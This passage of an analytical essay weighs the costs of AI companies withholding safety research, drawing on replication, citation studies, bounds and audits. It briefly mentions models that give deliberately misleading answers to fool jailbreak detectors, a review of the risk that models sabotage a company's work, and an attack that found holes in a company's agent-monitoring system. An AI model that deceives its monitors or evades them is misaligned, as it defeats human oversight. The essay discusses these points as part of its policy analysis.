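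They support the argument with the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on disclosure. The average was 40 out of 100, and they report that flagship developers' scores fell 9 points in a year. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for disclosing information about their models. None adequately reported how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, which matters because a model may have seen the answers. Their other example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026 with a public technical report, a risk assessment and evaluations by independent groups. But key sections of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the main safety claims.

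This is good evidence that outsiders can't check many important claims, but not that the claims are wrong. The Index scores companies' disclosure rather than individual claims, and the ranking of claim types from highly to barely reproducible is Vishwarupe and colleagues' own assessment, not a count of replications. Some of their other evidence concerns flaws that an exact repeat of a test wouldn't reveal. For instance, they cite work showing that models can give deliberately misleading answers that fool the programs used to detect jailbreaks. A reviewer who reran the same test with the same program would be fooled too, so access helps most when reviewers can change the test.

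They propose that authors list each safety claim in a paper, describe exactly which version of the model they tested and place the claim in one of three tiers:

| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not materially raise the risk of harm | Test questions, code, scoring rules and model version | Full conclusions |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for reviewers, with a public summary and reasons for redactions | Strong but qualified conclusions |
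| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim and the reasons for secrecy | Context only, not a decision to release a model |

People arguing about secrecy usually treat error checking and follow-up research together, but the controlled tier could separate them. In the invented example, suppose that staff catch half of the 12 errors and a confidential panel independently catches half of the rest. Three errors would remain, the same number as if the company had published. Secrecy would then leave no extra errors uncaught, though other researchers still couldn't build on the findings. The panel might well do worse in practice. Few people are qualified, many have ties to the companies, and Vishwarupe and colleagues would begin with at most five papers per conference cycle.

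Critics may also worry that stricter rules would drive companies away from the conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the prestige of peer review, and that a claim that cannot pass even confidential review deserves less trust. But companies can publish safety claims on their own websites, and the companies with the weakest evidence have the most reason to do so. If they did, the replication rate for conference papers would rise even though companies' safety claims were no more reliable overall.

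### Which findings get repeated

Any replication rate based on existing attempts also reflects how researchers chose what to repeat. Suppose 20 of 100 published findings are wrong. If researchers repeat ten that already look suspicious and five fail, the failure rate is 50%. If they repeat the ten with the cleanest code and one fails, it is 10%. Researchers tend to choose findings that are famous, surprising or easy to test, and publication bias affects which attempts are published. The follow-ups to emergent misalignment show how much attention one famous result can receive, but they are very weak evidence about a typical safety paper.

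Limited access to models further narrows the choice of findings to replicate. Schreiber and Goldstein could examine open models at many points during training, and so discovered that misalignment appears late. They could not do this for GPT-4o, the model in the original finding, because outsiders have no access to its intermediate versions. Instead, they had to test a lower learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment. The findings that companies withhold probably depend even more on models and data that only the company has.

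Outsiders can't repeat a withheld study, so only the company can measure the replication rate for withheld findings. Its staff could rerun a random sample of old studies, ideally ones they had no part in. Once the company has deleted the data or the exact version of the model it studied, nobody can repeat the experiment, even if the company later publishes everything it has.

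## Citation patterns as a proxy

Replication rates are relevant only to the errors that outsiders would have caught. Citations are the obvious proxy for the follow-on work that outsiders would have done. If many later papers cite a company's published safety research, that research seems to have contributed to a lot of other work, and comparable research that the company withheld would presumably have contributed about as much.

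Citation counts can measure the follow-on work lost when papers go unpublished only if the citing papers needed the cited ones, nobody else would have supplied the missing results, and withheld papers resemble published ones. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* credits Anthropic with 62 papers on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025, which received an average of 131 citations each. If Anthropic had withheld another ten papers, those assumptions would imply a loss of 1,310 pieces of follow-on work.

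### Two teams, one protein

Some of the best evidence on what citations measure comes from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines what happens when two teams work out the structure of the same protein and one is scooped, or beaten to publication.

In most fields it is hard to tell whether two papers answer the same question, and a scooped team may abandon its paper, leaving no record. Structural biologists, however, have to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before a journal will publish it. The archive hides the structure until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later, and releases it after a year even if no paper appears. It also groups proteins by how similar their chemical sequences are. Hill and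 Stein could therefore find teams that had finished the same or very similar proteins before they could see each other's results.

They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. In one, a team at the University of California, Irvine, uploaded a structure on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University uploaded a nearly identical one a week later. Irvine's structure became public in June, appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years. Leiden's became public in August, appeared in a less prominent journal and received 39.

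| Outcome | Winning projects | Effect of being scooped | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 88% | −2.6 percentage points | 1.0 |
| Published in a top-ten journal | 32% | −6.2 percentage points | 1.5 |
| Citations within five years | 28.8 | −21% | 4.5 |
| Among the most-cited tenth of papers | 15% | −3.6 percentage points | 1.0 |

The scooped paper received about 44% of the pair's citations. Of the winning projects, 28% came from top-50 universities, compared with 22% of the losing ones, so chance did not entirely decide who won. But adjusting for differences like this reduced the estimated citation loss only from 24.5% to 20.8%.

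The 21% citation gap measures the credit that the second team lost. It doesn't measure what the field would have lost if either team hadn't published. Without Leiden's paper, other biologists would have missed a confirmation of a structure they already had, and if Irvine had kept its structure secret, they would have waited nine more weeks for Leiden's.

Hill and Stein come closer to measuring knowledge in another part of the study, which looks at teams that had collected their X-ray data but not yet uploaded a structure when a competitor's came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer than those scooped later, and tended to broaden their papers. They were also 8 percentage points more likely (standard error 2.1) to use a technique that needs a similar known structure as a template, which suggests that even scooped teams built on the winner's result. The nearest equivalent in AI safety might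 be a record of who downloads and runs the code from a published paper.

### Citing without depending

The races also show that a paper can cite a result without depending on it. A third of the scooped papers cite the winning paper, although their authors had finished their structures before they could have seen the winner's. The Leiden team, for instance, discussed Irvine's structure to compare it with their own. If Irvine had withheld its paper, Leiden's would have lacked the comparison but would still have had its main result. Citation counts give equal weight to this kind of citation and one from a team that could not have started without the earlier paper.

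Authors cite papers they relied on, but they also cite papers as background, out of courtesy or to disagree with them. The H3 paper cites interpretability research as an inspiration, but nobody knows whether H3's designers needed that research. Work can also depend on a paper without citing it. An engineer who uses a published technique to fix a company's model may never write a paper, and a researcher who learned of the technique from a review may cite only the review.

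Citations also depend on who publishes a result and where. When both papers in a race appeared in ranked journals, the scooped one received about 16% fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4% after Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. A better-known team received 65% of the pair's citations when it beat a lesser-known one, while a lesser-known team received only 46% when it won, although the two kinds of team produced structures of similar quality on the measures available. So if a famous company withholds a finding and an obscure university team publishes it a month later, the finding may receive far fewer citations while the field loses very little.

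AI research has a similar pattern. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also finds that these papers are more insular and favour recent work. The extra citations could come from better research, more computing power or more attention, and citation counts don't distinguish between these causes.

Even when a citing paper depended on the cited one, its authors would have worked on something else if the cited paper had been withheld. The field would lose the difference in value between the two projects, which could be small. It could even gain, if the withheld paper would have drawn people to a method that later disappointed them.

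### Important results and close competitors

A highly cited result may be one that other people were about to find. In Hill and Stein's data for *Race to the Bottom*, projects in a race received an average of 26 citations within five years, compared with 17 for other projects. They suggest this happens because projects with the highest scientific potential attract the most competitors.

Ranking losses by expected citations can therefore put them in the wrong order. Suppose a team withholds a paper on a protein's structure that would have received 26 citations, spread evenly over five years, and a competitor publishes the same structure two months later. The follow-on work is delayed by two months, a loss of about one citation (26 × 2/60). Another team withholds a paper on a different protein's structure that would have received only 17 citations, but nobody else solves that structure within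 the five years, so all 17 are lost.

This may be less of a problem in AI safety. Structural biologists often know in advance which proteins matter, while AI safety researchers disagree about which problems matter, so when one team finds an important result, others may not be close to finding it too.

### One paper with 13,000 citations

Averages from published papers are also a poor guide because a few papers receive a large share of the citations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* lists 64 OpenAI papers with 17,709 citations, an average of about 278 per paper. But its data omit about 13,000 citations to OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback. Including them would raise the average to more than 470, and that one paper would account for 42% of OpenAI's total.

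An estimate for ten withheld OpenAI papers would then rise from about 2,800 lost citations to more than 4,700, although nothing about the withheld papers had changed. Readers can't tell from the average whether any of them would have been another such success, which is what matters most. Withheld work may also be the kind that attracts few citations wherever it is published. A company might withhold small engineering improvements, failed experiments or the details of a jailbreak, and defenders could use all three without writing papers about them.

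### Embargoes and late releases

An embargo offers a better test than average citation counts because the same paper is first secret and then public. Researchers could track its citations after release and compare them with those of similar papers that were published immediately. They would need to know when the laboratory finished and released each paper, and why it embargoed the ones it did. DeepMind's reported embargo would be a natural candidate.

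The researchers would also have to wait long enough to tell whether an embargo shortens the period of interest in a paper or only delays it. In an invented example, a paper receives 4 citations a month while people are interested in its topic, and interest lasts 24 months if the laboratory publishes it at once. A six-month embargo could cut that period to 18 months, because the topic still goes out of date at the same time, or it could move the whole period back by six months.

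| Months since the laboratory finished the paper | No embargo | Embargo, topic dates at month 24 | Embargo, interest lasts 24 months from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48 citations | 24 | 24 |
| 24 | 96 | 72 | 72 |
| 30 | 96 | 72 | 96 |

Up to month 24, nobody could tell a permanent loss of follow-on work from a delay. Gross could follow wartime patents for decades, but someone judging an AI company's embargo while it is still in force cannot wait that long. Even if the citations fully recover, the follow-on work happened six months late.

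Results released late by accident would also be useful. A paper might be delayed for a year because a lawyer had a backlog or an author was on leave, which has little to do with the paper's value. Researchers would need dated internal records and a similar paper that the same team released promptly, ideally chosen by someone who did not know either paper's citation count.

Anyone using citations to estimate the losses from secrecy would also have to allow for rediscovery. GCHQ revealed its work on public-key encryption two decades after outsiders had published the same ideas, so few people needed to cite GCHQ's papers. Their citation counts are therefore a poor guide to what an early release would have achieved. Leaving out every rediscovered result would exaggerate the average loss, because it would remove the cases where secrecy probably did the least harm.

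A study of near-identical papers, like Hill and Stein's, would be harder still. The Protein Data Bank records finished work that never reaches a journal and has an objective test of whether two teams solved the same problem. AI safety has no equivalent. The two sparse autoencoder papers of 2023 are one possible pair, but Hill and Stein's citation estimate drew on 2,514 projects. With the same variation between papers, a study of 20 pairs would have a standard error of about 36 percentage points instead of 4.5, and could not distinguish a 21% loss in citations from chance.

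### Counts of company safety papers

Applying any of these methods to AI companies would first require a reliable count of what the companies publish. Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, first reported 61 company safety papers, then corrected the total to 80 because an error in their code had left out relevant papers. The first count missed almost a quarter of the corrected total, even though all the papers were public.

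A commenter on the forum post *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* argued that the companies' total number of papers was tiny. They wouldn't have been surprised if researchers outside the companies had written more than 90 papers just on unlearning, or making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Delaney and colleagues found two unlearning papers from the companies. Someone replied that counting papers was not a good strategy. The figure of 90 was a guess, and more papers don't necessarily mean more progress.

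*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* uses a broader definition of safety and covers five companies and six American universities. It found 383 safety papers with a company author and 795 with a university author. The next table covers all generative AI papers from these companies and universities, not only those on safety, and splits credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
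|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

For safety papers alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations than any of the six universities. This supports the view that these companies produce a lot of influential safety research, and so have a lot they could withhold. But according to the study, citations don't account for originality, since companies often refine ideas that began in universities.

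Even the share of papers about safety is easy to miscalculate. The study reports 16% for companies and 12% for universities. Dividing its number of safety papers by the row labelled "All Generative AI" gives 20% and 14%, apparently because that row excludes the safety papers.

To measure how much research is about safety, *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 69,290 papers with usable abstracts from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four large machine-learning conferences in its sample accepted 5,279 papers in 2020 and 15,501 in 2025. A company that published 50 papers a year at these four conferences would have seen its share fall from 0.9% to 0.3%, even if it withheld no more research than before. Growth also makes citations hard to compare across years, because far more papers can cite a recent paper than could cite an older one at the same age.

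### Why a company's count can fall

A fall in the number of papers can also mislead. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found some evidence that companies and universities published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. It suggests that DeepMind may be holding papers back for competitive reasons and has shifted from pure research towards its Gemini products. But Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published notably less, and they have no commercial chatbot to protect. Part of the fall may therefore have a shared cause, such as a database that is slow to add new papers.

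A company may also publish less because it does less research. If it carries out 60 studies instead of 100 and still publishes half, its papers fall from 50 to 30 but the unpublished share stays the same. If it doubles its research from 100 to 200 studies but still publishes 50, the number of unpublished studies rises from 50 to 150.

An embargo can temporarily reduce the number of papers a laboratory publishes. Suppose a laboratory finishes ten papers a month and, starting in January, holds half of them for six months. It publishes five papers a month until June and ten a month from July, so its total drops from 120 to 90 that year and returns to 120 the next. The 30 missing papers will come out later, but someone who saw only the first year might conclude that the laboratory had stopped publishing a quarter of its research.

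Companies may also publish the same work in another form. An article reposted on Roughly Daily quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, on the "blogification" of research. Many companies now announce models and release code through blog posts and technical reports, which the analysis the article discusses did not track. Ghosh thinks the format matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check the work and build on it.

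### What the indexes miss

Many AI safety results appear in places that citation databases cover badly. OpenAlex, the database behind most of *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, contained no Anthropic papers, so the researchers collected them from the company's website. They left out system cards, which report many of the companies' safety tests. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extended an existing collection of safety papers by checking a list of 35 laboratories and some individual authors. A list like this helps, but it can miss groups that its makers don't know about and independent researchers who post on forums.

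Some results spread before anyone writes them down. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". If a researcher at another company hears about a method over lunch and starts work on it, that work happens whether or not the paper ever comes out. If the paper does come out, the researcher will probably cite it, and anyone using citations to measure the effect of publication will wrongly include work that began with the conversation.

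Citations also accumulate slowly. Hill and Stein counted them over five years, but a five-year count for a safety paper from 2025 won't be complete until 2030, when the models it studied will probably be obsolete. A six-month count would mostly reflect teams already working on the topic, who could add a reference to a nearly finished paper.

Citation counts include only citations from published papers. If companies become more secretive, they withhold papers that would have cited other people's research. Citations of open safety work would then fall even if the companies used it as much as before. Wider secrecy could therefore lower citation-based estimates of how much follow-on work is lost to secrecy.

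## Bounds, registers and the burden of proof

Citation counts, like the other proxies, give a single figure only under assumptions that outsiders can't check. The economist Charles Manski developed an alternative that gives the range of answers consistent with the available data, whatever the missing data might be.

Suppose a group of companies has produced 200 safety results and published 120 of them. Outside researchers judge 36 of the published results useful but haven't seen the other 80. The useful share of all 200 is 18% (36/200) if none of the unpublished results is useful, and 58% ((36 + 80)/200) if all of them are. The true share must lie in that range, whatever reasons the companies had for withholding results. The range is 40 points wide because 40% of the results are missing, so studying the published ones more carefully would not narrow it.

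### What an assumption buys

Assuming that the withheld results are useful no more often than the published ones narrows the range. Since 30% of the published results are useful, at most 24 of the 80 withheld results would be, and the upper end falls from 58% to 30%. The assumption is reasonable for a company whose unpublished work is mostly small improvements that nobody wrote up. Someone who thinks companies guard their best techniques would assume the opposite and get a very different range from the same data.

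| Assumption about the 80 withheld results | Useful share of all 200 | Who would reject the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% to 58% | Nobody |
| Useful no more often than published ones | 18% to 30% | People who think companies hide their best work |
| Useful at least as often as published ones | 30% to 58% | People who think most unpublished work is minor |
| Useful exactly as often as published ones | 30% | Both |

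Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions, but fewer people have reason to believe those conclusions. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility. Each camp in the dispute over secrecy would reject the assumption that the other needs.

New data can narrow the range without either assumption. If an auditor examined 20 of the 80 withheld results, chosen at random, and found 5 useful, a standard 95% interval would put the useful share of all 200 between about 21% and 38%. This range is narrower than the one implied by "at least as often" and only slightly wider than the one implied by "no more often".

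All of these figures depend on knowing that there are 200 results, and nobody has such a total for AI safety. If the companies had withheld 480 results instead of 80, the range without assumptions would run from 6% to 86%. Knowing how many results a company has withheld would therefore be useful, even if the company revealed nothing else about them.

Manski's method gives a less encouraging answer about the harm done by withholding, which is different from the useful share. Suppose each of the 80 withheld results would help with a different problem, and outsiders solve 20 of those problems within two years anyway. If the companies had shared everything, outsiders might have solved any number from 0 to 80, so sharing would have changed the number solved by somewhere between −20 and +60. A range like this always includes zero, because the unobserved outcome could have been the same as the observed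 one. Without assumptions, then, even a complete list of withheld results would not be enough to prove that withholding them did any harm.

If we assume that sharing never stops anyone from solving a problem, the lower bound rises to zero. This assumption is stronger than it sounds, because it rules out cases where wrong results mislead their readers or where people put in less effort, as programmers in the open group of the TopCoder contest did.

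### Records that would supply the total

A sealed register would provide the count directly. A company would record the question and plan of each safety project when it began. It could seal the record by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the document. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but anyone who later sees the document can use the hash to check that it has not changed. Outsiders would then know how many projects had started and could ask about those that never produced a paper.

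The FDA's register of drug trials is the best-tested model, although the FDA can read it. An older model is the French Academy of Sciences' practice of accepting sealed envelopes from scientists who want to prove later that they had an idea first. Wolfgang Doeblin sent one in February 1940 and died that June. When the Academy opened it in 2000, it contained important parts of the mathematics of random processes that Kiyosi Itô had worked out independently in the 1940s. But scientists choose what to deposit, and they rarely deposit failures. A company could similarly register a project only once it looked promising, describe it so vaguely that any outcome would fit, or enter twenty experiments as one.

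Audits could reveal more, because an auditor would read the results. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that third parties inspect laboratories under non-disclosure agreements, with full access to their safety research, and certify those that meet a basic standard of openness. The auditor could also draw the random sample of 20 or compare two companies' lists.

Outside evaluators have already had confidential access to other internal material. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements for overseeing the models that companies use in their own research. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, existing internal documents for a review of the risk that its models would sabotage its work, and answered METR's questions. David Rein of METR also spent three weeks attacking part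 of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These examples make confidential audits of research look feasible, although none of them covers unpublished research.

An audited company can still influence the findings if it chooses which documents the auditors see. Existing documents also leave out whatever nobody wrote down. Charnock and colleagues also cite evidence that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. That may be good for safety, but it would make an announced audit a poor guide to what the company publishes in other years.

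A rule that companies release everything after a fixed delay would eventually reveal the failures as well as the successes. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar arrangement in which developers would give sensitive facts about internal models to auditors and regulators first and to the public a little later. DeepMind's reported embargo on some papers is a voluntary version. How well any such rule works depends on when the delay begins and what is exempt. A company could avoid release by keeping a project formally unfinished for years or by classifying an embarrassing result as hazardous.

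*On closed-door AI safety research* also raises the possibility of a legal duty to publish, and warns in a footnote that laboratories might respond by relabelling safety work as capabilities research or doing less of it. Suppose, under such a duty, the companies with 200 results published 40 of the 80 they would have withheld and never started the other 40. Their published share would rise from 60% to 100%, even though they did a fifth less safety research.

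Laboratories could also share results with one another. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several forms of sharing, including exchanging alignment methods, reporting incidents and near misses, and testing each other's models, which OpenAI and Anthropic tried in a 2025 pilot. Two laboratories that exchanged complete lists of their results would learn how many they had both found, the figure capture-recapture requires. They would also duplicate less work, though university researchers would gain nothing directly.

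Felstead argues that competition law discourages such exchanges because companies fear that regulators will treat them as collusion. Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on this in 2024. Even with legal protection, each laboratory would gain most by receiving everything and contributing only its least valuable results, and outsiders could not tell if all of them did so. Felstead notes that very few details are public about how Frontier Model Forum members share information. A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* said that industry bodies range from cheap publicity exercises to organisations with real power, and asked how many staff the Forum has and whom they answer to. The post's author conceded that they probably should not have recommended supporting the Forum without independent evidence that it works.

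### A store of 722 manuscripts

In September 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had resolved more than 100 open problems in mathematics, but did not say which ones. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Although these are not safety research, they are a rare opportunity to examine a large store of results that an AI company had briefly kept to itself.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 in the release are about 9% of them. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. The remaining 3,600 or so problems may therefore include minor successes as well as failures.

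Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Some questions were so specific that other mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had generated them. If they are right, the total of 4,000 partly reflects how many questions the model happened to generate.

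Somebody could now search the literature for each of the 372 results. If a result was already in print, OpenAI's silence in September did other mathematicians almost no harm. If a mathematician posted the same result independently of OpenAI before 6 October, the dates would give a rediscovery lag. For the remaining results, nobody else seems to have had them yet, so the harm would remain unknown. The secrecy also lasted only weeks, which is too short for most rediscoveries to happen.

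Such searches are harder than they sound. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who keeps a list of the problems, did not know about. A new theorem may also rely on existing ideas. In August 2026 Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that, according to experts, some of the ten results OpenAI had just released used existing ideas without proper credit.

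Knowing the prompts would also help, because a model that was given a hint may have copied a result rather than rediscovered it. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had recommended publishing the prompts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, but Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs.

In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) had an AI system read the manuscripts on 38 of the 372 problems and look for earlier work. Xie lists "rediscovery without citation" among eleven recurring patterns, but calls the judgements provisional and gives no overall count. Xie chose the 38 problems for their prominence, and people have probably searched hardest for earlier solutions to famous problems. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5 of the 38 results were already in print. Without further assumptions, the share of all 372 could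 be anywhere from 1% to 91%. If the 38 had been a random sample, the 95% interval would be about 4% to 28%.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Infobae reports that outside experts found the mistake. The repository dates one of the three manuscripts 18 September. If that is when the model finished it, the error lasted up to 18 days inside OpenAI and about one day after release, although perhaps nobody at OpenAI was checking. Two manuscripts had meanwhile been built on the mistake, as critics of secrecy expect when a group builds on results that outsiders can't see.

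Internal review seems to have missed other mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that a checking tool called OSVerify found a substantial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, and that experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held, so an outsider who trusted them without checking would have come to little harm.

Some follow-on work also appeared within the month. One manuscript had set a limit on how small certain computing circuits can be, and Xie reported using a lemma from it to extend the limit to a much wider class of circuits. The proof is due in a separate paper. If it holds, the release led to at least one further theorem that would otherwise have had to wait until somebody else found the lemma.

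These observations would be harder to make in AI safety. Mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, and about 42% of the results come with a version that a computer can check. A safety finding about a company's own model may have no earlier literature to search. OpenAI also had little reason to think these theorems were dangerous, so the release provides no evidence about hazardous results.

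OpenAI has continued to withhold some mathematics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in late October the company announced a result on Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Mathematicians who met in London that month complained that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely. Waiting would spare readers a flawed proof, but it also leaves the checking to five people when hundreds might look for flaws.

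### The argument from missing evidence

Since nobody has measured the cost of withholding safety research, a defender of secrecy might argue as follows:

1. Nobody has shown that withholding AI safety research has a substantial cost.
2. A cost that nobody has shown should not count in a decision.
3. Therefore the cost should not count against secrecy.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 is true of the total cost, because no study has estimated it. It is less clearly true of particular cases. Research in other fields shows that delay reduces follow-on work, and supporters of secrecy such as Soares and Clark have conceded that secrecy sets research back. A reader who accepts those concessions could still accept premise 1 if they read "substantial" strictly enough.

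Premise 2 is weaker. A lack of evidence is informative only if evidence would probably have appeared had the cost been large. Suppose someone thinks a large cost and a small one are equally likely. If companies keep their files closed, the chance that no clear evidence surfaces might be 95% if the cost is large and 99% if it is small. Finding none should then lower the probability of a large cost from 50% to 49%. With a full register and regular audits, those chances might be 20% and 95%, and finding no clear evidence would lower the probability to 17%.

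The defender can fairly reply that some information about withheld research gets out. Researchers change jobs and talk, and a former employee who knew of a withheld technique that could have prevented a disaster would have a strong reason to speak. The absence of such reports should therefore shift an estimate by more than one percentage point. It tells us much less about ordinary delays and duplicated work, which no single employee would notice.

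Another error in Premise 2 is treating an unknown cost as zero. Homeowners who have never had a fire still buy insurance, even though they don't know what a fire would cost them. Decision-makers can likewise weigh a range of possible costs, even a wide one.

The argument works equally well against secrecy. Nobody has shown that withholding safety research prevents substantial harm, so by the same rule that benefit should not count in its favour. Suppose attackers independently worked out and used 4 of the 80 withheld results. If the companies had published all 80, attackers might have used any number from 0 to 80, so the effect of secrecy on the number they used lies somewhere between an increase of 4 and a decrease of 76. This range includes zero, as the range for the cost did. Applying premise 2 to both sides therefore leaves no reason to withhold research or to publish it.

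The size of the worst case does not by itself favour secrecy or openness. Some defenders of secrecy would say that it might prevent a catastrophe, while openness only speeds up papers, but a withheld defence could be the one that would have stopped a catastrophe.

A version of this dispute arose in the online discussion of Arthur Kantrowitz's essay against secrecy. The essay's reviewer expected secret organisations to have much more waste than outsiders see, because people who waste money have every reason to use secrecy to conceal it. Gregory Lewis agreed that secrecy has such costs, but he disputed Kantrowitz's further claim that the damage grows with time. He held that whoever makes that claim must show that it is true.

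The difference affects how long a group should keep secrets. If secrecy brings benefits worth 10 units a year and costs 6, a group can sensibly continue indefinitely. If the annual cost starts at 2 and rises by 2 each year, it equals the benefit in the fifth year and exceeds it from the sixth. The reviewer agreed that this was probably the main uncertainty between them.

Lewis was right that the two claims need separate evidence. An organisation might hide a constant amount of waste for decades, so the existence of hidden waste does not show that the waste is growing. But the reviewer's point limits what Lewis can conclude from the lack of visible decline, because an organisation looks healthier when it is better at hiding waste. Neither had the internal records needed to tell a healthy agency from one that hides its problems well.

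People often assign the burden of proof to whoever makes the claim, but another common rule assigns it to whoever holds the evidence. The FDA follows the second rule when it requires drug companies to submit their trials, since no patient could run those trials alone. The same rule would require AI companies to give auditors counts, dates and samples of their unpublished research. It would not require anyone to assume that this research shows serious harm, and a company might have a good reason, such as a real hazard, to share some of it only in confidence.

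### Choosing a default

A laboratory has to decide whether to publish each result while evidence about the costs of withholding it remains poor. It could publish unless someone gives a reason not to, withhold unless someone gives a reason to publish (as MIRI did from 2018), or judge each case separately.

Lewis preferred to judge case by case, with a group disclosing information in whatever way helps well-meaning people most relative to malicious ones. This often favours open publication, for example when nobody would misuse the result or when the people who might misuse it already know it. In other cases it favours telling only a few defenders. Such judgements take time, however, and the people who make them often have a stake in the answer. If a company has 80 unpublished results, has time to judge only ten, and withholds by default, the other 70 stay secret although nobody has found them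 dangerous. Even if the company published by default, someone would still have to write the papers, so *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests outlets for quick, tentative research notes.

The best general argument for withholding first is that a group can reverse that decision later but can't recall a published result. How much this matters depends on the likely hazard, how much is lost by waiting and whether anyone learns anything in the meantime. In an invented example, publishing a harmless result is worth 8 units now or 6 after a year, and publishing a hazardous one at any time does 100 units of harm.

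| Policy | Average value if 10% of such results are hazardous | Average value if 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Wait a year, find out which are hazardous, publish the rest | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, publish all | −4.6 | 4.9 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 |

If 10% of results are hazardous, waiting a year is clearly best, provided that someone uses the year to find out which ones. If only 1% are hazardous, publishing at once is better, and the two policies break even at about 2%. Waiting without learning anything is worse than publishing at once in both columns. So reversibility supports a pause only if someone uses it to examine the hazard.

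The unilateralist's curse is a related argument for caution. If ten laboratories hold the same hazardous result, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Each laboratory therefore has reason to be more cautious than its own judgement suggests, and to consult the others before publishing. But one laboratory's silence may achieve little, because if the other nine behave as before, the chance of publication only falls to 61%.

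Withholding is also less reversible than it looks. By the time a group releases a safety test, a model that should have been tested with it may already be in use. Staff leave, data disappear and people forget, as John Hampton's team forgot its lorcainide trial. A laboratory that counts on being able to publish later therefore needs to preserve the result and set a date to review it.
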